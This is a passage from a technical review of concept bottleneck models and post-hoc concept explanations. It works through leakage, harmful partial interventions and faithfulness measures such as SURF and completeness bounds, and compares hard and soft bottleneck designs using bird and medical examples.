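Espinosa Zarlenga relies heavily on interventions to show that a leaky model still uses its concepts. On the 22-concept task, several leaky designs failed this test because their accuracy did not rise as the concepts were corrected, including joint CBMs with logits, large hybrid CBMs, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. When the same designs had all 112 concepts, their accuracy did rise, though for some only slightly. Missing concepts therefore seem to make a label predictor more likely to bypass the concepts it has. After the fully corrected loss was added, correcting concepts again improved accuracy in all three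 designs.

The loss did not work for every design. On AwA2 with nine concepts, it made jointly trained soft CBMs more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but their accuracy fell as concepts were corrected. In a soft CBM, correcting a concept also overwrites the leaked information, as in the tumor-grade example. The defense of benign leakage therefore applies to models that keep the extra information separate from the values a user corrects. It gives little support to ordinary soft CBMs, because their concept scores themselves contain the leaked information.

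A model that passes the test may still depend on more than its concepts. Suppose the label predictor for the 100 birds uses "striped chest" to choose the pair of species and the unnamed unit to choose within the pair. If the encoder misses a sparrow's stripes, a correction changes the label from "crow" to "Savannah sparrow", as it should, so the model passes. But "striped chest: yes" still accompanies two different species, and correcting the named concept can't reveal what separates them. Debot and Marra (2025) make the general point in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that training a model to use its concepts as much as possible is a weaker requirement than training it to rely on its residual path as little as possible.

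If changing the predicted concepts does not change the label, that is good evidence against faithfulness, because concepts that have no influence on the label cannot be the reason for it. An intervention that does change the label establishes that the concepts are part of the reason.

### When a correct correction makes things worse

The fully corrected loss trains a model for the case in which a person has checked every concept, but real users will check only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only some concepts have been checked. The paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, revises the earlier position by proving that sufficiency and localization do not prevent harmful corrections.

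The proof uses a small artificial model, presented here as a medical example. Suppose a patient's true risk score is 1 point for smoking plus 10 points for high blood pressure. Each is present in half of the patients, independently of the other. Only smoking is a named concept. The residual is a single unit that is 1 if exactly one of "predicted smoker" and "high blood pressure" is true, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can compute whether the patient has high blood pressure by comparing this unit with the smoking prediction.

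A patient smokes and has high blood pressure, so the true score is 11. The encoder misses the smoking, which leaves only one of the two, high blood pressure, and the residual is 1. The label predictor combines "non-smoker" with a residual of 1, infers high blood pressure, and outputs 10, which is one point too low.

Now a doctor correctly changes the concept to "smoker". The residual is still 1, but combined with "smoker" it implies normal blood pressure. The output falls to 1, so the correction increases the error from one point to ten.

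If the encoder makes this mistake for 1% of patients, the residual falls short of full sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1, and localization holds exactly. With a rarer mistake and more points for blood pressure, the shortfall can be arbitrarily small while the average squared error after correction grows without limit.

The theorem undermines the two conditions more than it does the training method. In this example, the fully corrected loss would be high, so training with it would push the residual towards storing blood pressure directly, and the problem would disappear. The correction also changes only the size of the errors, since the same 1% of patients get a wrong score before and after. For a bird classifier, where one wrong species is usually as bad as another, this particular construction would not reduce accuracy.

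The experiments therefore matter more for judging the fully corrected loss. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes, this time using the annotations for each image instead of one list per species. For each set, they trained three hybrid CBMs, then corrected the 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average label error on the birds. An order counts as harmful if, at some point before the end, the average error is higher than it was before any correction.

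| Hybrid CBMs on CUB | Change in error, all concepts corrected | Largest rise along the way | Harmful orders | Accuracy before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special loss | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| Fully corrected loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Fully corrected and monotonic loss | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Without a special loss, giving the model all the true concepts made its label predictions worse on average. Training with the fully corrected loss fixed this, but in 91.2% of the orders in which a user could correct the concepts, the predictions were still worse at some point than with no corrections.

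To reduce this, Verghese and colleagues added a monotonic loss. During training, the algorithm corrects a random set of concepts, then corrects one more. The penalty is the increase in label error from that last correction, or zero if the error falls. Only the residual and the label predictor are trained on this penalty, because the encoder could otherwise reduce it by changing its concept predictions, perhaps for the worse. Harmful orders fell to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

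The percentages make the harm seem larger than it is, because they count any rise in average error, however small. The largest rises averaged 0.0054. If the error is the usual logarithmic one, a rise of that size is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 80% to 79.6%. But these are averages over many photographs, and a user corrects one photograph at a time. A step that barely changes the average could make predictions much worse for some photographs and better for others.

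A harmful correction also isn't always a sign of hidden information. Take the earlier label predictor for ravens and crows, t = 10a + 10b − 12, and a crow with an unusually thick bill and no wedge-shaped tail. If the encoder gets both concepts wrong, the scores are (0, 1), t is −2, and the label is correctly "crow". If a user then corrects only the bill, the scores become (1, 1), t is 8, and the label changes to "raven". The two errors had canceled out, and the user removed only one. This label predictor uses only the two named concepts, so its explanation is faithful throughout.

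But cancellation can't explain why harm depends on what the concept set leaves out. In simulations with five named concepts and up to 15 hidden ones, Verghese and colleagues found more harmful orders when the hidden concepts had more influence on the label. The bird models showed the same pattern with less complete concept sets. The researchers' explanation is that the label predictor learns to use the scores and the residual together, errors included. Correcting the scores leaves the residual unchanged, which produces combinations that were rare or absent during training.

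### Letting the residual change too

If a stale residual is the problem, one could update it whenever a user corrects a concept. The residual stochastic CBM of Marcou and colleagues does this. For each image, it predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of the concepts and of the unnamed variables, including how strongly each pair varies together. When a user sets the concepts, the expected residual logits move from μᵣ to

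μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (z − μ꜀).

Here μ꜀ is the vector of predicted concept logits and z is the vector of corrected ones. Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance among the concepts, and Σᵣ꜀ is the covariance between the residual and the concepts. With one concept and one residual variable, suppose the predicted logits are −1 for the concept and 0 for the residual, the concept's variance is 1, and the covariance between the two is 0.5. If a user corrects the concept's logit to 2, the residual's logit rises by 0.5 × 3, to 1.5.

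With the fully corrected loss and all 22 concepts corrected, this model identified more than 90% of the birds, above the 84.9% possible from the true concepts alone. It stayed responsive even with 500 residual variables. It also did better than a concept embedding model when a user corrected only a few concepts, which is the case that matters most in practice. However, the reported accuracies are averages over random corrections, so they don't show how often a correction does harm.

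The mechanism works only if the model has learned that the concept and the residual vary together for a given image. Marcou and colleagues warn that this covariance may be small even when the two are clearly related across images, because the predicted averages can account for that relation. The residual would then hardly change.

Updating the residual makes the model easier to correct, but it doesn't make the explanation more complete, because unnamed variables still influence the label.

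### Whether a partial explanation is enough

The original objection remains that a hybrid model can, by design, give two photographs the same list of concepts but different labels. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this a possible loss of "inference value", because a user can no longer fully reconstruct the model's reasoning from the list.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this isn't specific to leaky models, because a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This reply fails if the standard is faithfulness. If a hard CBM with only stripe concepts outputs "Savannah sparrow" for a song sparrow, its prediction is wrong, but "striped chest" is the complete reason for it. Missing concepts limit how well the list explains the bird's true species, but not how well it explains the model's output.

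A more convincing reply is that a partial explanation can still be useful. Experts often give partial explanations themselves. A birder may say "it was the streaking, mostly, and something about the way it sat". Someone choosing between a model that identifies 73% of the birds and explains itself in part, and one that identifies 48% and explains itself fully, may reasonably prefer the first. Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion to grade faithfulness allows this choice. But a list of detected concepts looks the same whether it accounts for nearly all of a decision or very little of it, so the user also needs to know how much of the decision the list explains.

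Debot and Marra propose a measure for this, the Sidechannel Independence Score. They run the model twice, once normally and once with the residual replaced by values that do not depend on the image, such as values drawn at random from those seen in training. The score is the share of images that get the same label both times. If the model rounds the concepts before passing them on, the score also puts a lower bound on consistency. With a score of 0.9, a reader could predict at least 90% of the labels from the list of concepts alone, which guarantees a consistency of at least 0.8.

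An incomplete concept set limits how high this score can be. The residual stochastic CBM classified 91.8% of the AwA2 animals correctly, but the nine true concepts alone allow an accuracy of at most 76.2%. Unless the model's predicted concepts reveal more about the animal than the true ones do, at least 15% of its labels must change when the residual is switched off. The same limit applies to any model whose accuracy exceeds what its concepts allow, however well it responds to corrections.

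Debot and Marra found that leading models with residual paths rely heavily on those paths when trained only for accuracy. Adding a penalty for differences between the two runs substantially reduced this reliance and made interventions more effective. A label predictor that is too simple also increases the reliance, just as it increases leakage in ordinary CBMs. Their example is a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the two concepts can't compute this label, so the model has to use the residual path even though the concepts fully determine the answer.

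Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports such figures for a language model with eight billion parameters. The model's internal representation has three parts: about 33,000 concepts that it learned from labeled examples, about 100,000 that it "discovered" by itself, and a residual. Each part adds to the scores of the possible next words, so one can calculate exactly how much it contributed. On text held back from training, the concepts supplied over 84% of the total.

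Even with that average, the residual could often determine the output. Suppose the concepts contribute 8.4 points to "sparrow" and 8.2 to "finch", and the residual adds 1.4 and 1.8. The model outputs "finch", by 10.0 to 9.8. The concepts contributed 82% of the score for "finch", but without the residual the model would have output "sparrow".

Guide Labs also removed the residual entirely and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence because it concerns the model's outputs, though individual answers can change while a benchmark score stays the same. The larger uncertainty is about the 84%, which combines concepts that people defined in advance with concepts that the model found without human labels. The second kind makes up three quarters of the concepts, and the published figure does not separate the contributions of the two kinds.

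## Whether explanations added to a finished network have the same problem

A network trained without concepts computes the label from its whole hidden state, the list of numbers that summarizes the input. A post-hoc explanation names only some of the information in that state. The rest still reaches the output, much as non-concept information does through the residual paths that some CBMs deliberately include. Two inputs can therefore have exactly the same concept scores and still get different labels, which cannot happen in an ordinary CBM.

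### Concept directions

The last hidden state of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, consists of 2,048 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Post-hoc methods look for directions in this space that match concepts. To find a direction for "striped", TCAV takes photographs that a user has sorted into striped and not striped, and fits a linear classifier that separates their hidden states. It uses the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. ICE and CRAFT need no sorted examples. They collect the hidden states of many images from one class and search for a few directions whose combinations approximate them all. A person then names each direction after looking at the images whose hidden states extend furthest along it.

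An image's score for a concept is how far its hidden state extends along the concept's direction. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) call such a concept a "virtual neuron" because it has an activation for every input, even if the network has no matching unit. The last step is to give each concept an importance, a weight for how strongly it affects a class.

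Suppose that a sparrow classifier has only three numbers in its last hidden state and computes

t = 2h₁ − 2h₂ + 4h₃,

which it converts into a probability of "Savannah" with the logistic function. A researcher has found that "striped chest" lies along the first axis and "warm-colored chest" along the second. The explanation lists these two scores with their importances, 2 and −2.

| Photograph | Hidden state | Striped chest | Warm-colored chest | t from the explanation | t in the network | Network's output |
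|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | Savannah, 93% |
| H | (0.9, 0.2, −0.6) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.0 | Le Conte's, 73% |

The directions and importances are both correct, but a user who adds up the values in the explanation gets an 80% probability of "Savannah" for both photographs, because the explanation leaves out the unnamed third number that determines the label.

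With five directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, hidden states can vary in 2,043 other dimensions without changing any of the five scores. This variation is harmless if the output barely depends on those dimensions. If h₃ had a weight of 0.01 instead of 4, the explanation would be nearly perfect. So one has to measure how much of the output the named directions account for.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

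Many researchers have tested post-hoc explanations by deleting concepts. Li and colleagues remove a concept with direction v from a hidden state h by making the smallest change that sets its score to zero,

h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v,

and record how much the output changes. Removing "striped chest" lowers t by 1.8 for both G and H. This correctly shows that stripes matter, but the result would be the same whatever the third number was, so the test can't reveal that something is missing from the explanation.

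*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) raises other objections to deletion. A score of zero may not mean that the concept is gone, and removing one concept may disturb others. Deletion can also produce hidden states that no real image would, and the network's behavior on them may not reflect its normal behavior. Kumar and Ahuja instead define faithfulness as the distance between the network's output and the output that a "surrogate" rebuilds from the explanation alone.

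The choice of surrogate matters a lot. The test that came with ICE uses the concept scores to reconstruct the whole hidden state, then runs the network's own final layer on it. The test for another method, ConceptSHAP, trains an extra network with about a million parameters to do the reconstruction. No user could do either calculation mentally, so a good result doesn't show that a person could work out the output from the explanation. Both tests also leave out the importances shown to the user and check only one class per image.

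Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses the simplest surrogate available. The surrogate multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds the results, as in the column "t from the explanation". One of SURF's two error measures is the average difference in the class scores before they become probabilities. The other is half the sum of the differences in probability over all classes, which ranges from 0 to 1. This second error is 0.13 for photograph G and 0.53 for H.

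To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja made an explanation that was perfect by construction, because its directions and importances were the weights of the network's final layer. They then randomized the importances, and later the directions too. ICE's test still gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. In one version of ConceptSHAP's test, the surrogate's label matched the network's for 9% of images when the explanation was perfect and for 98% when it was completely random. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.86 when the importances were random, and to 0.88 when the directions were too.

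Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object. Each method found five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Surrogate chose the network's label |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% |

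Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That verdict seems harsh for the bottom four, which nearly always lead to the right label, as the last column shows. Their surrogates most likely give that label far too little probability, but 99% agreement is a good result if the concern is that the same concepts might come with different labels.

But the surrogate needs the explanations for all 101 classes to choose a label, which is 505 concepts, while a person who asks why the network output "camera" would look at five. The agreement also depends on the network, and for the sparse autoencoder it fell to 72% on InceptionV3 and 62% on VGG11. In a task of estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.1 years.

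Another possible objection is that SURF misuses some of the methods. CRAFT, for instance, rates a concept by how much the output varies when the concept changes, and these ratings weren't meant as weights in a sum. That may explain part of CRAFT's poor result. But it isn't clear what users should do with the concepts if they can't add them up to get the output.

MCD divides the hidden state into one group of directions for each concept and one more for the remainder, and the parts always add up to the network's output. In the sparrow example, the remainder would be h₃. Nobody can show this part to a user in a meaningful form, so Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero before measuring. Finding more concepts shrinks the remainder, and MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts before leveling off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the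 two error measures.

### How far the remainder can move the output

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derive limits on the damage. They treat a set of concepts as an encoder, which turns the hidden state into concept scores, and pair it with a decoder, which turns the scores back into an approximate hidden state. This gives three errors, each a root mean square over many inputs:

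- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between the original and the rebuilt hidden state.
- The fidelity error, FE, is the difference between the network's output and the output it computes from the rebuilt hidden state.
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest output error that any predictor could achieve using only the concept scores.

They are related by

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE,

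where L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's remaining layers, a bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the hidden state. (Some training methods for CBMs try to keep such a constant small.) The left inequality holds because the network's own layers, applied to the rebuilt hidden state, are one of the predictors that MCE considers. The right one follows from the definition of L.

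In a collection that contains only photographs G and H, the decoder rebuilds both hidden states as (0.9, 0.2, 0). The rebuilt states are off by 0.3 and 0.6, so RE is 0.47. L is the length of the weight vector (2, −2, 4), which is 4.9, so FE can be at most L × RE, or 2.3. The actual errors in t are 1.2 and 2.4, which gives an FE of 1.9. Because the two photographs have identical scores, the best prediction anyone could make from the scores is the midpoint between 2.6 and −1.0. It misses each value by 1.8, so MCE is 1.8.

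Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts from five discovery methods. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it at an earlier point, where the hidden state still has separate values for 49 places in the image. The bound covers the worst case, where the whole reconstruction error points in the direction that most affects the output, but most of the error pointed in other directions. At the earlier point, errors at different places also partly canceled out when the network averaged over those places.

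The bound is therefore too high by a factor of four to ten, but it is still useful because a low value guarantees that the class scores are close on average. It doesn't guarantee that the labels agree for images near a boundary.

Kůr and colleagues also trained new predictors on the concept scores to see whether the fidelity error came from a poor decoder. The new predictors reduced the error by at most about 9%. Unless they missed a much better predictor, most of the error comes from information that the concepts lack, as in the sparrow example.

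Another bound covers the contributions an explanation assigns to individual concepts. If the decoder and the remaining layers only compute weighted sums plus a constant, the contributions add up exactly to the output computed from the rebuilt hidden state. Even then, they describe that output rather than the network's original one. With a nonlinear decoder, the contributions don't add up exactly, and the bound on the total error was roughly 250 to 700 times the actual error, too loose for practical use.

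### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

A post-hoc CBM keeps a finished network's hidden layers, fits a set of concept scores to them, and trains a new label predictor that receives only these scores, so information the scores leave out can't affect the predicted label. But the images usually have no human annotations for these concepts, which makes it less certain what the scores mean.

The accuracy of the labels doesn't settle that doubt, because Mahinpei and colleagues' random planes and Park's shuffled annotations also supported accurate predictions. This can happen because, as Schmalwasser and colleagues prove, if the hidden states vary in only m dimensions, m or more random directions almost always allow a label predictor to recover them exactly and reproduce the original network's output. In the sparrow example, scores along almost any three directions are enough to solve for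 h₁, h₂ and h₃. Real hidden states appear to vary in far fewer dimensions than they have numbers, so a modest number of scores may be enough for them too.

Many post-hoc CBMs get their concept labels from another model, such as CLIP, and that model makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when the mistakes matter. Suppose that the concept scores are weighted sums of the hidden features, passed through a standard function such as the logistic, and that training finds the best weights for the machine-made labels. These weights are also the best ones for the true labels if and only if, for every hidden feature, the average of

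(machine label − true label) × feature

over all images is zero.

For example, a feature might be 1 for photographs with water and 0 for all others. If a labeling model wrongly reports a boat in 20 of 100 water scenes and makes no other mistakes, the average is positive, and the concept encoder will learn to treat water as evidence for boats. If the model instead reports ten boats that aren't there and misses ten that are, all in water scenes, the errors cancel for this feature. The effect of the errors depends on whether they follow a pattern that the hidden features can represent.

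The researchers tested this on computer-generated images of single objects in 36 classes, defined by shape, color and texture. They trained a label predictor in the usual way and also applied a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Labels correct, trained predictor | Labels correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
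| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

In the second row, a quarter of the labels were wrong, yet the concept predictions were almost perfect. Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition, because a flip can only lower the label of a concept that is present and raise the label of one that is absent. On average, flips turn labels of 1 and 0 into 0.75 and 0.25. Both stay on the correct side of 0.5, so rounding still gives the correct concepts even though the exact scores shift.

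Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, rarely detected the concepts in these artificial images. Its concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from most images. With the fixed rule, the model was barely better than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time, but the results with the trained predictor showed no sign of this failure.

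Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting such patterns by measuring the correlation between the label errors and the hidden features. Grounding DINO scored best of the three labeling models, with a correlation of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but it led to by far the worst result with the fixed rule. The correlations differ only slightly and don't account for the size of the errors, so on their own they are a poor basis for choosing a labeling model.

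Concept scores can also be inaccurate when the concepts are learned from correct labels on other images. When the researchers learned the concepts from abstract patterns, the concept scores were 98% accurate on those patterns but 77% accurate on the objects, and the fixed rule got 21% of the classes right. Concept accuracy tended to fall more when a simple classifier could more easily tell the two sets of images apart (a correlation above 0.9). Testing how easily the sets can be told apart doesn't require concept labels for the new images.

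### Outputs that are exact sums of concepts

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also removes the remainder, but it keeps the network's later layers. It starts from a finished network and inserts a sparse autoencoder at a hidden layer. The autoencoder describes the hidden state with a few active concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384, rebuilds the state from those concepts, and passes only the rebuilt version to the later layers. If the sparrow classifier worked this way with its two concepts, G and H would both get an 80% probability of "Savannah". On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the change lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

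The networks are of a special type called B-cos. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. For any one image, all the later layers therefore reduce to a single weighted sum, and the score of each class is exactly

score of class c = Σₖ (contribution of concept k to class c).

In one photograph of a school bus, for example, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same arithmetic divides each concept's activation exactly among the image's pixels, so a user can see which parts of the image activated the concept.

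Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used these sums to examine a photograph of basketball players that the network had labeled "volleyball". Concepts they describe as balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball classes. A heat map for each class would have shown which parts of the image contributed to it, but not that the two classes shared the same concepts.

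The weights in the sum change from image to image, so the same activation of "wheel" can add more to "school bus" in one photograph than in another. The explanation accounts for each output exactly, but a user can't use the weights from one photograph to predict the output for another.

The autoencoder also finds its concepts without human labels, and some are hard to interpret even though their contributions are exact. At an early layer, a handful of concepts were active in every image and contributed to every decision, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average hidden state. Concepts present in every image do little to explain why one photograph got a different label from another.

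Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable each concept was on a scale from 1 to 5. They found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the individual channels of an ordinary B-cos network. Showing which pixels had activated a concept helped most at early layers, where it raised ratings by about half a point. Some concepts still got low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that a faithful explanation is not necessarily interpretable. They leave open whether a network without these low-rated concepts could be as accurate.

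The concepts' names are a separate source of error. The researchers had an automatic tool suggest names for the concepts in the basketball photograph and picked the best of its top three for each. The concept they describe as a person in a shirt became "rugby", and the one for limbs became "flexible". A user who read that "rugby" had contributed to "volleyball" would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the number reported for that contribution was correct.

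The set of concepts isn't unique either. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer with different limits on how many concepts could be active at once. The resulting concepts had a matching score of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one, so many concepts recurred but the lists differed. Each version accounts exactly for its own outputs, so exactness is no reason to prefer one list of concepts over another.

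## Whether limiting what the concept scores carry restores faithfulness

If two images with the same concepts get different labels because the scores carry hidden information, the natural remedy is to keep that information out. The strictest designs researchers have tried pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Looser ones keep the continuous scores and penalize information in them that goes beyond the concept.

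### Passing on only yes or no

A hard bottleneck gives the same label to all images with the same rounded list of concept scores. In the raven example, the label predictor computes t = 10a + 10b − 12 from the scores for "thick bill" (a) and "wedge-shaped tail" (b). A soft model labels the original photograph "raven" and the altered one "crow". A hard model rounds both photographs' scores to (1, 0), so t = −2 and it labels both "crow". If the bird is a raven, both labels are wrong, but a user can see why, because the list doesn't include the wedge-shaped tail.

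This rules out attacks like Opsahl and Antun's, but it doesn't make the model stable. Suppose the bill has a score of 0.80 and the tail's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The probability of "raven" then rises from 71% to 75% in the soft model, but from 12% to 99.97% in the hard model. A tiny change to the image can still change the label, but only by flipping a concept, which the user can then compare with the picture.

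After the concept scores are rounded, an encoder can pass on hidden information about the species only by predicting a concept incorrectly. Mahinpei and colleagues showed with random planes that this protection weakens as the number of concepts grows.

Researchers also use "hard" for some models that do not round the scores. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) treat each score as a probability. For every image, their model draws 200 random yes-or-no lists according to these probabilities, runs the label predictor on each, and averages the results. Park's hard model also averages over lists.

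With averaging, the same rounded list can again lead to different labels. In the raven example, the label predictor gives "raven" a probability of 99.97% when both features are present, 12% when one is, and almost zero when neither is. The average probability of "raven" is 53% for scores of (0.95, 0.49) and 45% for (0.80, 0.49). Both pairs round to "thick bill, no wedge-shaped tail", but the first gets the label "raven" and the second "crow".

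Averaging does rule out large jumps. If the model draws each concept separately, a change of 0.01 in one score moves the average by at most one percentage point, however large the label predictor's weights are. In the sparrow model, a hidden gap of 0.04 moved the output from 98% to 2%. With averaging, the same gap could move it by at most four points.

How much accuracy a hard model loses depends heavily on how complete the concepts are. With all 112 bird concepts, which determine the species, Park's hard model identified 67.3% of the birds and the soft one 67.5%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) trained both kinds jointly and found a larger gap on birds, 65.0% for the hard model and 70.8% for the soft one. But when *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* kept only 45 of the 112 concepts, the hard model reached 56.1%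 and a soft joint model 72.3%.

### Training the label predictor on true concepts

In independent training, the label predictor learns only from human annotations, so even if the concept scores differ slightly between species, it can't learn that a score of 0.83 for stripes means one species and 0.79 another.

This does not ensure that the same list gets the same label. The annotations are all 0 or 1, so training does not determine the output for scores in between. The formulas t = 10a + 10b − 12 and t = 10a + 10b − 18 both give the correct label for each of the four possible lists, but for scores of (0.90, 0.35), the first outputs "raven" and the second "crow". Each formula's boundary also separates some images whose scores round to the same list.

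*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces the recommendation to combine independent training with hard concepts to Margeloiu's 2021 paper. It attributes the lower accuracy of independent training to the two parts of the model being unable to communicate during training. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments, a soft model identified 63.9% of the birds after independent training and 70.8% after joint training. On the animal dataset AwA2, the figures were 85.2% and 87.6%.

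Limiting what the concept scores carry helps when people correct concepts. Havasi and colleagues found that sequential and joint soft models quickly lost accuracy as users replaced predicted concepts with true ones, while independent and hard models gained it. One of their joint models identified 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of the photographs.

### Predicting concepts that fit together

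Havasi and colleagues argue that hard models lose accuracy partly because they predict each concept separately. Suppose a bird's belly is either red or rufous, and the encoder gives each color a score of 0.5. If a hard model samples the two concepts separately, it predicts both colors a quarter of the time and neither color another quarter of the time. A soft model avoids this problem because its label predictor can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean the belly is one color or the other.

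The autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and all the earlier answers. Once it has sampled "yes" for "red belly", it can give "rufous belly" a probability near zero. The label predictor still receives only yes-or-no values.

| Model | Birds: all concepts correct | Birds: label correct | Hospital: all concepts correct | Hospital: label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
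| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The hospital task is to predict a patient's warning score, from 0 to 15, using concepts such as "severe fever". On both tasks, the autoregressive model predicted labels about as well as the best soft model and predicted concepts much better than the joint models did.

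The bird figures overstate what hard concepts contribute. The soft independent model and the hard model learn concepts the same way, so their concept accuracy should be similar. It differs by 20 points, probably because Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. They also gave the hard models a more flexible label predictor. On the hospital data, where both models trained for the same number of passes, their concept accuracy was identical, and the autoregressive model still gained about two points on concepts and labels.

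Predicting concepts in sequence is slower, taking about six times as long per pass on the hospital data. It also complicates interventions, because a user may correct the last concept before the earlier ones. In that case, the model samples lists of concept values that contain the user's answer and gives more weight to those in which that answer was likely.

Park proposes a simpler way to make concepts fit together. The model first estimates how likely the image is to belong to each of up to 200 latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts, and then predicts each concept separately within each class. Suppose two classes, "black bird" and "brown bird", are equally likely, and black wings and a black tail each have a probability of 90% in the first and 10% in the second. If a user confirms black wings, the weight of the first class rises to 90%, and the probability of a black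 tail rises from 50% to 82%. The model identified 72.4% of the birds, five points more than the ordinary hard CBM. After a user corrected the five most uncertain concepts, it identified 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the hard CBM.

Better concept predictions cannot make up for missing concepts, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables. They also train a small network to predict these variables from the named concepts alone, so a user can choose between a prediction that uses the side channel and one that the named concepts explain completely.

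The same network lets them estimate how complete the concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

This is the share of the available information about the label y that the concepts c contain, where x is the image. In the earlier collection of 100 sparrows, crows and ravens, "striped chest" provides 1 bit of the 1.85 bits needed to identify the species, so C is 0.54. With the side channel on, the model was as accurate as a soft joint model when concepts were missing, and turning it off gave the same accuracy as having no side channel. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites this work for the claim that side channels make interventions less useful. However, Havasi and colleagues found interventions about as effective as with a complete concept set, except on birds with only one or two groups of concepts.

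### Allowing soft scores only where concepts run out

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a compromise between hard and soft bottlenecks, using decision trees both to measure leakage and to confine it. The first tree uses only yes-or-no concept predictions. Where the continuous scores can split one of its final groups further, the model adds a small tree for that group. The other groups still use only the yes-or-no predictions.

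With 45 bird concepts, for example, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers fall into the same group. The extra tree separates them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is above 70%. The researchers first calibrate the scores, so that about 70% of the birds with a score of 0.7 have the feature.

Two images with the same rounded list reach the same group. They can get different labels only if that group has an extra tree, and then the user can read the exact rule that separated them. In a test with the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, only three of 15 groups needed an extra tree. Users therefore know for which inputs the list fully explains the label, much as Jacovi and Goldberg suggested. The rule still doesn't explain why one woodpecker got a score of 0.75 and another 0.65. That difference could come from leakage or from how clearly the breast is visible.

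The researchers also measured how often the rules extracted from a model reproduce its output. For the trees this was 100%, because the rules are the model itself. For a neural label predictor that also outputs logical rules summarizing its behavior, it was only 47% on the bird dataset.

The restricted tree was only slightly more accurate than a purely hard tree. On birds it reached 47.4%, compared with 46.5% for the hard tree and 55.6% for a tree that could use soft scores everywhere. Taking the scores from a jointly trained encoder raised the restricted tree's accuracy to 56.6%, but a score of 0.7 from such an encoder no longer means that the feature is present 70% of the time.

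### Making each score predictable from its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training rewards a score for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. A score that encoded the entire image would satisfy this objective, as long as the concept could be predicted from it.

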